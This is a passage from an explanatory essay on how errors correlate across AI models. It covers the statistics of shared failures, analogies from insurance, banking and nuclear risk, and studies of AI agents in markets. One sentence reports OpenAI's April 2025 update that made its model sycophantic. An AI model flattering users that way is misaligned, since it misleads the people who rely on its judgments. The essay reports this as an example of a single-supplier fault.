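If the two models agreed on 91 per cent of the questions, the result would be 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

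Shared mistakes also affect testing, since developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate. Using a marker from another company doesn't solve the problem if it makes the same mistakes as the model it marks.

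Agreement between models, or between one model's repeated answers, is weak evidence that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, studied models that answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. In a smaller, exploratory check, two of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers with GPT models more often than chance would predict.

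The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is easy to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The same outcome is subtracted from all three models' forecasts, which raises the correlation between their errors even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people independently guess at random around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the events happen. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each person's guesses is 0.01, so the correlation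 between their errors is 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or 0.96. So a correlation of 0.77 is little evidence of a shared bias. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, but this comparison is valid only if the earlier research calculated them in the same way. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

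### How much a second supplier helps

A company that uses two models wants to know how often both will be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If one model is wrong with probability *p*₁, the other with probability *p*₂, and their error correlation is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

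The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. For error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the square root is about 0.065.

| Error correlation ρ | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% |

The last row is the maximum, because the two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Suppose a company asks both models a yes-or-no question and has an employee check every case where they disagree. If the models' errors were independent, the company would miss one error in every 200 cases. At a correlation of 0.26, it would miss about one in every 45. That is still less than half as many as it would miss using the better model alone, so the second supplier helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

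Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims in five datasets were true. For the main comparison, they read each model's judgment from its activations with a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on claims with known answers. The average error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

Even so, choosing models from different families barely reduced their shared errors. With one kind of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 per cent, so pairs from different families did slightly worse. One reason is that two of the five families contained only one model, and those two models were less accurate than average. When the researchers left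 them out, the second probe gave 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair, and the figures for the first probe did not change.

The formula shows why a lower correlation made so little difference. In the example above, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint errors from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent. Halving both models' error rates at the higher correlation would lower joint errors to 1.3 per cent. Across individual pairs in the experiments, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so testing a particular pair is much more useful than checking that its models have different makers. The experiments are less direct evidence about what models write, because the comparison of families used probes, but the correlation between errors in the models' written verdicts was similar overall.

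Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the data. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

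Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program from Virginia failed on 2,297 of the million tests and one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times, even though the correlation between their errors was only about 0.22. A correlation that adds only a percentage point or two to the joint failure rate when errors are common can account for nearly all joint failures when errors are rare.

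Independence is also hardest to check for rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two models fail together less than once in a million uses would take three million tests without a joint failure.

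### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Most of these studies compare models with a hypothetical pair that has the same accuracy but makes errors independently. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that even programs with nothing in common would fail together more often than such a pair if some inputs are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, therefore asked how much excess agreement remains after accounting for the difficulty of each question. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and Kim and colleagues'.

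They used a method from psychology called item response theory, which researchers use to analyse exams. In simplified notation, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(*a* × *s* + *e*).

Here *s* is the model's ability, *e* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how much ability matters for that question. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these numbers from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They then checked whether two models erred together more often than their abilities and the ease of the questions would predict.

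Most of the excess agreement disappeared when Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty. Some pairs of models that had looked strongly correlated became slightly negatively correlated. When they used the same method but treated every question as equally easy, the correlations were as high as in the earlier work, so allowing for difficulty explains the difference. On this reading, models mostly fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them.

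The method has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. Suppose ten identical models take an exam. Each question gets either ten right answers or ten wrong ones. The method rates the first kind as extremely easy and the second as extremely hard, so it detects no excess agreement, even though the models are identical.

When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models' errors seemed unrelated. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models' errors began to look correlated. They repeated the test with their own models, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty random forests, all one type of model, looked independent when analysed alone, but not after the researchers added other types. If all the leading language models are similar, an analysis of those models alone could miss the similarity.

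Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. The data cannot determine which baseline is right, because that depends on what agreement the researcher considers ordinary. They advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance, include varied models and questions, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

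For HELM, they leave open whether the models are really independent once difficulty is taken into account, or are too similar for the method to tell. For Hugging Face, they conclude that some real similarity remains. When they allowed models to have two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two groups. These groups matched who had made the models and how, rather than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at.

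The objection most weakens the finding about the overall level of agreement. It may also weaken the finding about accuracy, because the questions that strong models still get wrong are likely to be the hardest. Goel and colleagues checked this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so the two studies differ on how much of the agreement is due to difficulty. The objection is weaker against the finding that models from one company err together more often. All the pairs answered the same questions, so difficulty alone cannot easily explain why some pairs agreed more than others.

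Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict these differences between pairs. They compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, as a computer does to shrink a file. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share a lot of structure. They removed the part of the result that came only from the answers' length and characters.

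On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common chose the same wrong answer less often. The correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, the similarity of their answers in meaning, and the fact that nearly every model is prone to certain wrong answers. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the way models produce their answers affects which mistakes they share. Tieman and Markou add that the number of suppliers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together.

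### What the dispute changes for users

When every available model fails someone, the difficulty of the case does not change the harm. If two models both miss a patient's tumour, the patient is no better off because the image was hard to read. A hospital that wants to know how often this will happen should count all the joint failures among its own patients, including those that difficulty would explain. Toups and colleagues likewise write that joint failures have the same effect on society whether or not difficulty causes them. They did not adjust their baseline for difficulty, because an input that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person.

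The cause of shared errors matters when the hospital decides what to do. If two models miss the same tumours because they learned from similar images, a third model trained on different patients might find them. If the images are too blurred for anyone to read, another model would add little, and the hospital would do better to take new images. The hospital can't tell which cause is responsible from excess agreement alone.

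Comparing models with people can help show whether a human check would catch the models' shared failures. In the audit of commercial systems, ten people had labelled each image in one collection of faces. The systems were more likely to fail together on images about which the people disagreed, but they also failed together on some that nearly everyone labelled in the same way. A human check would catch many of those failures. In the skin lesion data, by contrast, the two models failed together no more often than independent errors would predict when both dermatologists were right, but their outcomes still coincided more than chance would predict when both dermatologists were wrong. A doctor's check would therefore help less than the doctor's average accuracy suggests, because the models' shared errors tend to fall on images that doctors also misjudge.

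In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, many applicants were rejected by every firm even when the firms used a variety of models. The simulation assumed that each firm interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If all the firms use one model, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms each pick a quarter of the applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent get none. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

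The results were different when each firm could hire only one person. With a single shared model, the applicants who found work got jobs they preferred, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's argument that sharing an algorithm mainly changes who gets a limited number of places. The firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model, because the applicants whom human raters had scored highest were less likely to be hired. They did best with the latest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

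Almost all this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. It is much less informative about faults that one company introduces by itself. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 came from changes to its own training, so a business that could have switched to another supplier for the four days the update lasted would probably have avoided the worst effects.

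## Why uncertainty and sharing multiply each other's cost

Suppose each of a thousand applications has a 1 per cent chance of failing this year because of a flaw in the model it uses. On average ten will fail, whether they all use one model or each has its own. But the actual number can be much further from ten if the applications share a model and nobody is sure how often that model fails. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) connects sharing with uncertainty, arguing that the systemic risks of widely shared models have no easily identifiable bounds because the models have emergent capabilities.

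### The variance of the number of failures

Let *n* be the number of applications, and let θ be the flaw rate, the probability that a given flaw makes an application fail in a given period. Nobody knows θ exactly, but people can have a best estimate, μ, and some idea of how far off it may be. The variance σ² is the average squared distance between μ and the values θ might have. A finished model has one definite flaw rate, so σ² describes how uncertain people are about the model, and good tests can reduce σ² without changing the model.

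The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts, plus the covariance of every ordered pair of distinct parts. The covariance of two failures is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities, so it is zero if they are independent.

1. Take one application by itself. Averaged over all the values θ might have, its chance of failing is μ, and the variance of its outcome is μ(1 − μ). This holds whether or not it shares its model.
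2. Take two applications with separate models, and suppose that the flaw rates of these models are independent and equally uncertain. The chance that both applications fail is μ × μ, so the covariance is zero.
3. Take two applications of the same model, and suppose that for any given θ they fail independently. The chance that both fail is then θ². The average of θ² is μ² + σ², so the covariance is σ².
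4. Among *n* applications there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs.

The variance of the number of failures is therefore

with separate models: *n*μ(1 − μ)

with one shared model: *n*μ(1 − μ) + *n*(*n* − 1)σ²

The third step has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs, with θ in place of the difficulty of an input.

The added term is the product of *n*(*n* − 1), which comes from sharing, and σ², which comes from uncertainty. It is zero if only one application uses the model or if θ is known, because σ² is then zero. Doubling the number of applications makes the term about four times as large, and so does doubling σ. If ten times as many applications adopt a model, σ has to fall to about a tenth of its value to keep the term the same.

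### A thousand applications

Suppose a model has a 98 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it never fails, and a 2 per cent chance of having a flaw that makes half of its applications fail. Then μ is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, and σ² is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01², or 0.0049.

If each of the thousand applications has its own model of this kind, about 20 of the models will be flawed and about ten applications will fail. The variance of the number of failures is 9.9, so the standard deviation (its square root) is about 3. The chance of more than 30 failures is less than one in ten million.

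If all the applications share one model, the average is still ten failures, but the variance is 4,905 and the standard deviation is 70. A result near the average is unlikely, because there is a 98 per cent chance of no failures and a 2 per cent chance of about 500.

The table gives the standard deviation of the number of failures and compares this uncertainty with a case where everyone knows that each application has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

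| | θ is known to be 1% | θ is either 0 or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand separate models | 3 | 3 |
| One shared model | 3 | 70 |

In this example, sharing does no harm if the flaw rate is known, and uncertainty does no harm if every application has its own model. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Testers would notice within minutes if a model failed half the time in ordinary use, so a real flaw of this size would have to depend on something they had not thought to try.

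The shared model looks safer if we ignore the worst outcomes. A manager who prepares for all but the worst 5 per cent of outcomes would allow for 15 failures with separate models and none with a shared one. Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013), in *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, describe the same problem in insurance. They modelled 10,000 policies, added a 0.1 per cent chance of a crisis that would make losses more likely on all of them, and calculated the cost of the capital an insurer would have to hold. Adding the crisis hardly changed the cost if the insurer held enough for 99 per cent of outcomes, but made it almost nine times as high if the insurer held enough for the average loss in the worst 1 per cent. Their formula for the variance also gives 4,905 for the thousand applications.

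### Several models with related flaws

Most markets lie between one model and a thousand. Suppose that *k* models each serve the same number of applications, and that their flaw rates have a correlation of *r*. About one pair of applications in *k* shares a model and has a covariance of σ². The other pairs use different models and have a covariance of *r*σ². The added term is therefore roughly

*n*²σ² × (1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*r*)

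For the thousand applications, this gives the following standard deviations.

| Number of models | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 61 |
| 5 | 31 | 44 | 54 |
| 10 | 22 | 40 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 35 | 50 |

As the number of models grows, 1/*k* approaches zero and the added term approaches *n*²σ²*r*, so adding more models can't reduce it below that value. At a correlation of 0.25, going from one model to ten reduces the standard deviation from 70 to 40, but going from ten to 1,000 reduces it only to 35.

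Using more models lowers the chance of a large failure but raises the chance of at least one failure. With two independent models, the chance that at least one is flawed is almost 4 per cent, about twice the chance with one model. A single flawed model would then cause only about 250 failures. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 2,500, but it rises to about 1 in 190 if flaws in the two models have a correlation of 0.25.

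The correlation *r* here describes how much finding a serious flaw in one model should make people expect a similar flaw in another. It is different from the error correlations that researchers have measured between language models, so a low error correlation on exam questions doesn't establish that *r* is low.

The formula also covers applications that inherit a flaw only partly. Each application then counts as a separate model, and *r* is the correlation between the flaw rates of two applications after adaptation. Adaptation has to lower *r* a great deal to make much difference, because the standard deviation depends on the square root of *r*. Lowering *r* from 1 to 0.25 only halves the standard deviation.

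### How harm grows with the number of failures

Sharing a model does not change the expected number of failures. If 500 failures do 500 times as much harm as one, sharing does not change expected harm either, and somebody who cares only about expected harm has no reason to prefer separate models. The argument for caution therefore holds only if harm grows faster than the number of failures.

If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, expected harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its mean. For the thousand applications, that is about 110 with separate models and 5,005 with a shared one, or 46 times as much.

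The argument doesn't depend on harm growing as the square. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) proves a more general result for loans. When defaults depend more strongly on a common factor, losses are larger in the convex order, which means that expected harm is at least as high whenever each further loss does at least as much harm as the one before. *Comparison Results for Exchangeable Credit Risk Portfolios* reaches a similar conclusion for loans that share an uncertain probability of default. The total loss is riskier when that probability is more spread out.

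But sharing reduces expected harm if each further failure does less harm than the one before. Suppose the main harm is the work of finding and repairing a flaw. With a thousand separate models, about ten would fail and need repair. With one shared model, engineers would most likely have nothing to repair, and at most one model.

A nuclear reactor has spare pumps and valves, so one failed pump may do no damage, but the failure of every pump that does the same job can be a step towards melting the core. To estimate the chance of such an accident, engineers multiply the failure probabilities of the parts involved. This is a mistake if the probabilities for two similar pumps come from the same data, because an error in the estimate then affects both. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US electricity industry's research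 institute, calls this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. In a simulation, engineers should draw one failure rate from the range of possible values and use it for all the similar pumps.

The chance that both pumps fail is then μ² + σ² instead of μ², as in the third step of the derivation. In the example, the chance that two applications both fail is 0.5 per cent if they share a model and 0.01 per cent if they use separate models. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but an accident that requires two failures is 50 times as likely with the shared model.

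The effect in real plants is usually much smaller. In several plant models EPRI examined, it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10 per cent. It tends to be small when most routes to an accident don't depend on several similar parts failing together, and when engineers have separate data on parts used in different systems. It grows quickly with uncertainty, which EPRI measures by a range factor. With a range factor of 3, pairs of similar parts can account for about 18 per cent of the total risk before the correlation changes the total by a tenth, compared with about 2 per cent with a range factor of 10.

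### Known flaws with a common trigger

The derivation assumes that applications of one model fail independently once θ is fixed. This is reasonable if each failure depends on what a particular user types, but wrong if a single event triggers the flaw in all the applications at once.

Suppose engineers know that a certain event has exactly a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and that every application of the model will fail when it does. Then θ is 1 per cent, with no uncertainty, and the expected number of failures is still ten. But the standard deviation is now almost 100, because either nothing fails or all thousand applications fail on the same day. A shared disaster therefore doesn't require uncertainty about θ. Knowing about the flaw helps only if somebody uses that knowledge to repair the model, block the trigger or prepare for the failure.

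Busse and colleagues give the example of a hailstorm that damages many insured cars at once. An insurer may know very well how often hail falls and still have to pay all the claims together. Nuclear engineers call the equivalent problem a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, quoted in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024), requires at least two components to fail, or to have faults that would make them fail when needed, because of a shared cause. The failures or faults must also occur close enough together in time to put the plant's safety in doubt. The paper's model allows for staggered failures, in which one cause disables several components at different times. Timing matters for AI applications too, since the same flaw may do less harm if hospitals encounter it in different weeks.

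Busse and colleagues also compare a lasting problem with a recurring one. In their model, each insurance policy is exposed to a risk six times. In one version, a single random draw decides whether all six exposures take place in a crisis. In the other, each exposure has its own draw. Pooling more policies leaves some variance in both versions, but six times as much with a single draw. An undiscovered flaw resembles the single draw because it stays in the AI model from one period to the next, whereas hail varies from year to year. Averaging over many periods therefore partly reduces the variation from a trigger of known frequency, but not the uncertainty from an unknown flaw rate. The comparison leaves out repairs, but a developer who discovers a flaw can often remove it before the next period.

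### Risks that pooling cannot remove

Bankers use almost the same model for loans. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, analyse a portfolio in which every borrower defaults with the same probability, *Q*, which depends on common factors such as the state of the economy. For any given *Q*, the borrowers default independently. They show that the covariance of two defaults is the variance of *Q*, so defaults are independent only if that variance is zero. Similarly, the covariance of two failures is σ² when applications share a model.

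In a large portfolio, luck with individual borrowers nearly cancels out, and the share of loans that default depends almost entirely on *Q*. The loss in a bad year, such as the worst in a hundred, therefore grows in proportion to the number of loans, and adding more loans of the same kind doesn't diversify the portfolio further. Frey and McNeil note that this can justify one of the capital rules in Basel II, an international standard for banks. By the same reasoning, a million applications built on a popular foundation model are proportionally no safer than ten thousand.

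Frey and McNeil also compared four kinds of distribution for *Q* that had the same average and the same correlation between defaults. The distributions differed noticeably only beyond about the 99th percentile, so the average and correlation were enough to describe most outcomes, but not the rarest and worst. Similarly, μ and σ² don't determine the size of a once-in-a-thousand disaster, so people with the same estimates of both can reasonably disagree about it.

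In insurance, the unknown quantity is the number of claims to expect. Meyers and Schenker, in *Parameter Uncertainty in the Collective Risk Model*, start with a best estimate, λ, and multiply it by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of *c*. The variance of the number of claims is then

λ + *c*λ²

If λ is *n*μ and *c* is σ²/μ², the second term is *n*²σ², nearly the same as the added term for a shared model. The small difference arises because the formula counts claims, which can happen more than once, rather than applications, which either fail or don't. Meyers and Schenker showed that when the estimate itself is uncertain, a customer's losses do not become almost perfectly predictable relative to its size, however large it is. Actuaries had often assumed that they would.

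The table gives the calculated average cost of insurance that pays only for losses above the expected amount, as a share of the customer's expected losses. In the last column, the insurer is uncertain about both the number and the size of claims, with a standard deviation of about 32 per cent for each.

| Customer's expected losses | Estimates are exact | Estimates are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 8.3% | 19.1% |
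| $5 million | 3.8% | 17.6% |

The relative cost is more than halved for a customer five times as large if the estimates are exact, but barely falls if they are uncertain. Meyers and Schenker tested their model on a very large sample of real customers and found that allowing for this uncertainty made the model significantly more accurate, though it still did not fit the data perfectly.

Insurers who overlook this uncertainty may seek more of the risk. *A Note on Parameter Risk* (Venter and Sahasrabuddhe, 2015) compares them to a trader in an old fable who buys eggs for 10 cents each, sells them for a dollar a dozen and hopes to make up the difference by selling a lot. The trader loses 20 cents on every dozen, so selling more increases the loss. An insurer that has set its price too low is in the same position, but its calculations may make a large business look very predictable, which tempts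 it to sell more policies. The paper adds that a larger business provides more data for future estimates but doesn't reduce the risk from the current business.

*Portfolio-aware scenario transfer of reserve movements* (2026), which studies how much insurers at Lloyd's of London revise the money they set aside for claims, builds the limit into its formula. One part of the formula shrinks as an insurer grows, and another stays the same however large the insurer becomes. The paper also includes a warning that the usual rules for pooling apply only if the variance is finite. The number of failed applications can't exceed *n*, so its variance is always finite, but the variance of the financial losses may not be.

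All three professions have trouble measuring the part of the risk that their customers or components share. In simulations by Meyers and Schenker, an insurer needed several hundred yearly records to estimate it accurately, more than any single customer can provide, so Meyers and Schenker combined the records of many customers and assumed that the same uncertainty applied to all of them. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that engineers generally have a lot of information about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail from a common cause.

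The problem is worse for foundation models, because only a few leading models exist at any time and their developers soon replace them. A figure such as the example's 2 per cent chance of a flaw would have to be largely a judgment. However, σ² multiplies the whole added term in the formula for *k* models, so it cancels out in comparisons between different numbers of models. A regulator could therefore estimate what fraction of the added variance a second or third model would remove, even without knowing how likely a flaw is, but would still need an estimate of *r*.

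## When a shared flaw becomes a catastrophe

Sharing a model raises expected harm only if each additional failure does more damage than the one before. This can happen when people have nothing to fall back on, when there are too few specialists to repair everything at once, when failures cause more failures, or when the damage is permanent.

A hospital that has to close its emergency department can send patients to nearby hospitals, unless the same flaw has closed their emergency departments too. Backup systems also lose their value when they share a flaw with the system they are meant to replace. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining several AI safety techniques helps only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions.

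When repair capacity is limited, harm can grow with the square of the number of failures. Suppose engineers can repair 20 applications a day, one after another. If 10 applications fail, the work takes half a day, and the average application is out of use for a quarter of a day. If 500 fail, the work takes 25 days, and the average application is out of use for 12.5 days. Fifty times as many failures cause 2,500 times as much lost time. A company that hosts a model can avoid the queue by repairing the model once for all its customers, but this doesn't undo any harm their applications have already done.

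Failures can also spread. If each one causes *b* others on average, and each of those causes *b* more, then ten initial failures lead to a total of

10 ÷ (1 − *b*)

This is 20 if *b* is 0.5 and 100 if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, failures keep spreading until few applications are left to fail. When *b* is close to 1, making systems slightly more dependent on each other can turn a minor problem into a disaster.

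People usually get through a bad year by recovering in later years, but permanent damage prevents that recovery. A bank can rebuild its reserves after heavy losses, but not after it has closed.

### Similar models in finance

Economists have long studied how losses in financial markets cause further losses. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds and bought $90 million of them with borrowed money. If the bonds lose 5 per cent of their value, the fund's own money falls from $10 million to $5 million. It has to sell $45 million of bonds to bring its debt back to nine times its own money. If many funds sell the same bonds at once, the price falls further and they all have to sell more.

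This danger is older than AI, but Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that AI could make it worse. The paper summarises their report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. If investors rely on a few foundation models, the models may recommend similar trades to all of them and react to bad news in the same way. AI also speeds up the reaction, leaving less time to intervene.

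Credit decisions could become more alike too. Cecchetti and colleagues compare reliance on a few pre-trained models with lenders' existing reliance on a few credit-scoring models. If every lender's model rated the same kind of business too risky at the start of a recession, those businesses could not borrow, and some would fail. Their failures would make lending to similar businesses look even riskier.

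Discovering a shared flaw could also cause a crisis. AI models learn from past data, so their estimates of the risk of rare disasters tend to be poor. If many institutions have underestimated the same danger, news about it could lead them all to sell at once, even if the disaster never happens. Cecchetti and colleagues add that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Banks that learned of a flaw in a model they all used might rush to sell whatever they had bought based on its output.

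Nearly all of this is hypothetical. Cecchetti and colleagues describe risks that "may emerge", and their historical comparisons, such as the near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008, don't involve AI. They can document only the adoption of AI. According to the European surveys they cite, banks use it most often for customer support, for detecting fraud and money laundering, and for sorting clients or transactions into groups. Asset managers use it mainly to support decisions that people make. A mistake shared by many customer-service assistants could annoy millions of people without affecting bond prices.

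The lack of observed cases is less reassuring because regulators don't have good data. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities around the world, said its members' monitoring of AI was at an "early stage". It found market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

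Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, was more worried about cyberattacks when he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026. He asked financial institutions to make sure they could respond to and recover from attacks, and called for resilience among their most important suppliers (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also warned about heavy borrowing by investors. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his concern about the growing investments that AI companies and large technology companies make in each other. These investments could lead to a crash even if every model worked perfectly.

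Financial authorities also have ways to interrupt a spiral of selling. Many exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, and central banks can lend to institutions that are short of cash. Cecchetti and colleagues want authorities to consider using circuit breakers more widely and lending faster. They think adjusting existing tools will probably keep the system resilient, though they acknowledge uniform models may require something new.

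### A simulated freight market

Some markets discourage everyone from making the same choice. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated such a market, in which 50 companies used AI agents to hire trucks from 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent saw the carriers' prices, customer ratings and daily capacity, then ranked three carriers. If its first choice was full, the load went to the second and then the third. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices.

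On the first day, the agents mostly chose the same few carriers. In the standard version, which used OpenAI's model, the three most popular carriers received 79 per cent of first choices on average. The most popular carrier changed when the researchers generated a new set of carriers, but for any given set it was the same across all three companies' models, so a shipper would not have avoided the queue by buying from a different AI company.

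The agreement did not last, because full carriers turned loads away and agents began to try cheap carriers that had no ratings yet. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 per cent to about 12 per cent. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share of recent choices had settled at 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if agents had chosen at random. This shift raised average prices for shippers by about 80 per cent. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended with a similar share, so the limits on capacity were the main cause of its decline.

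Changing what the agents could see helped more than giving them a mix of models. When the list also showed how much room each carrier had left that day, the top three carriers' final share fell from 46 to 29 per cent (both figures come from a comparison with more runs of the standard version), and the shippers' average gain from a delivery doubled. Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models gave a share of 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered when all the shippers used the same one. With all 20 carriers listed, the top three's share was highest with Google's model, at 51 per cent. With Anthropic's model, it never exceeded 31 per cent, however many carriers were listed.

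Ezaki and colleagues also tried a simple formula that scored the carriers identically for every shipper. With the full list, only 23 per cent of loads found a truck, compared with about 90 per cent when language models chose. Strong agreement was expensive in this market, but the market stopped working only when agreement was complete. The language-model agents had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, which probably gave them enough variety to avoid a breakdown.

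The simulation leaves out some ways a real market could suffer lasting damage. Carriers never go bankrupt, and unreliable ones deliver as well as the rest. Rising prices also pushed shippers away from the crowded carrier, whereas in the bond example falling prices force funds to sell more. The experiment is good evidence that shared preferences need not cause lasting concentration, but it provides little evidence about markets where price changes reinforce the shared behaviour.

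### What insurers do about correlated losses

Insurers have a financial interest in knowing whether many customers could suffer the same loss at once. If they think this is likely, they should charge more, limit what they pay, or refuse to cover AI.

Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a white paper by Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. A hurricane damages one region in one season, so an insurer can limit its losses by selling policies elsewhere. A flaw in a widely used foundation model could cause losses in many industries and countries, and Gallagher Re considers the total hard to estimate with existing methods. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) makes a similar point about reliance on a few cloud and AI providers. Lockton Re and Armilla, two other firms in the insurance business,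 go further in a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, arguing that loss histories and other standard tools become unreliable for this kind of risk.

The most detailed recent study is *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026. The university's researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). The study distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. Using a second supplier can protect a company against concentration but still leave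 it exposed to correlation.

The study also sorts risks by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. These factors resemble the two that multiply each other in the variance of a shared model's failures. Ordinary insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. Losses are harder to manage if a known cause can affect many companies, or if nobody can tell how an error arose or who is liable for it. The worst are systemic risks whose size and causes people can hardly determine in advance. For very large losses, the researchers suggest that governments may have to share the cost with insurers, as some do for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

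These are informed opinions, and nearly three-quarters of them came from one company's executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost.

Insurers' decisions about their own money are a better test. Zurich and the university list rising premiums, lower limits on cover, more exclusions and stricter demands for documentation as signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI, rather than excluding it. Insurers who expected a catastrophe soon would probably have done more.

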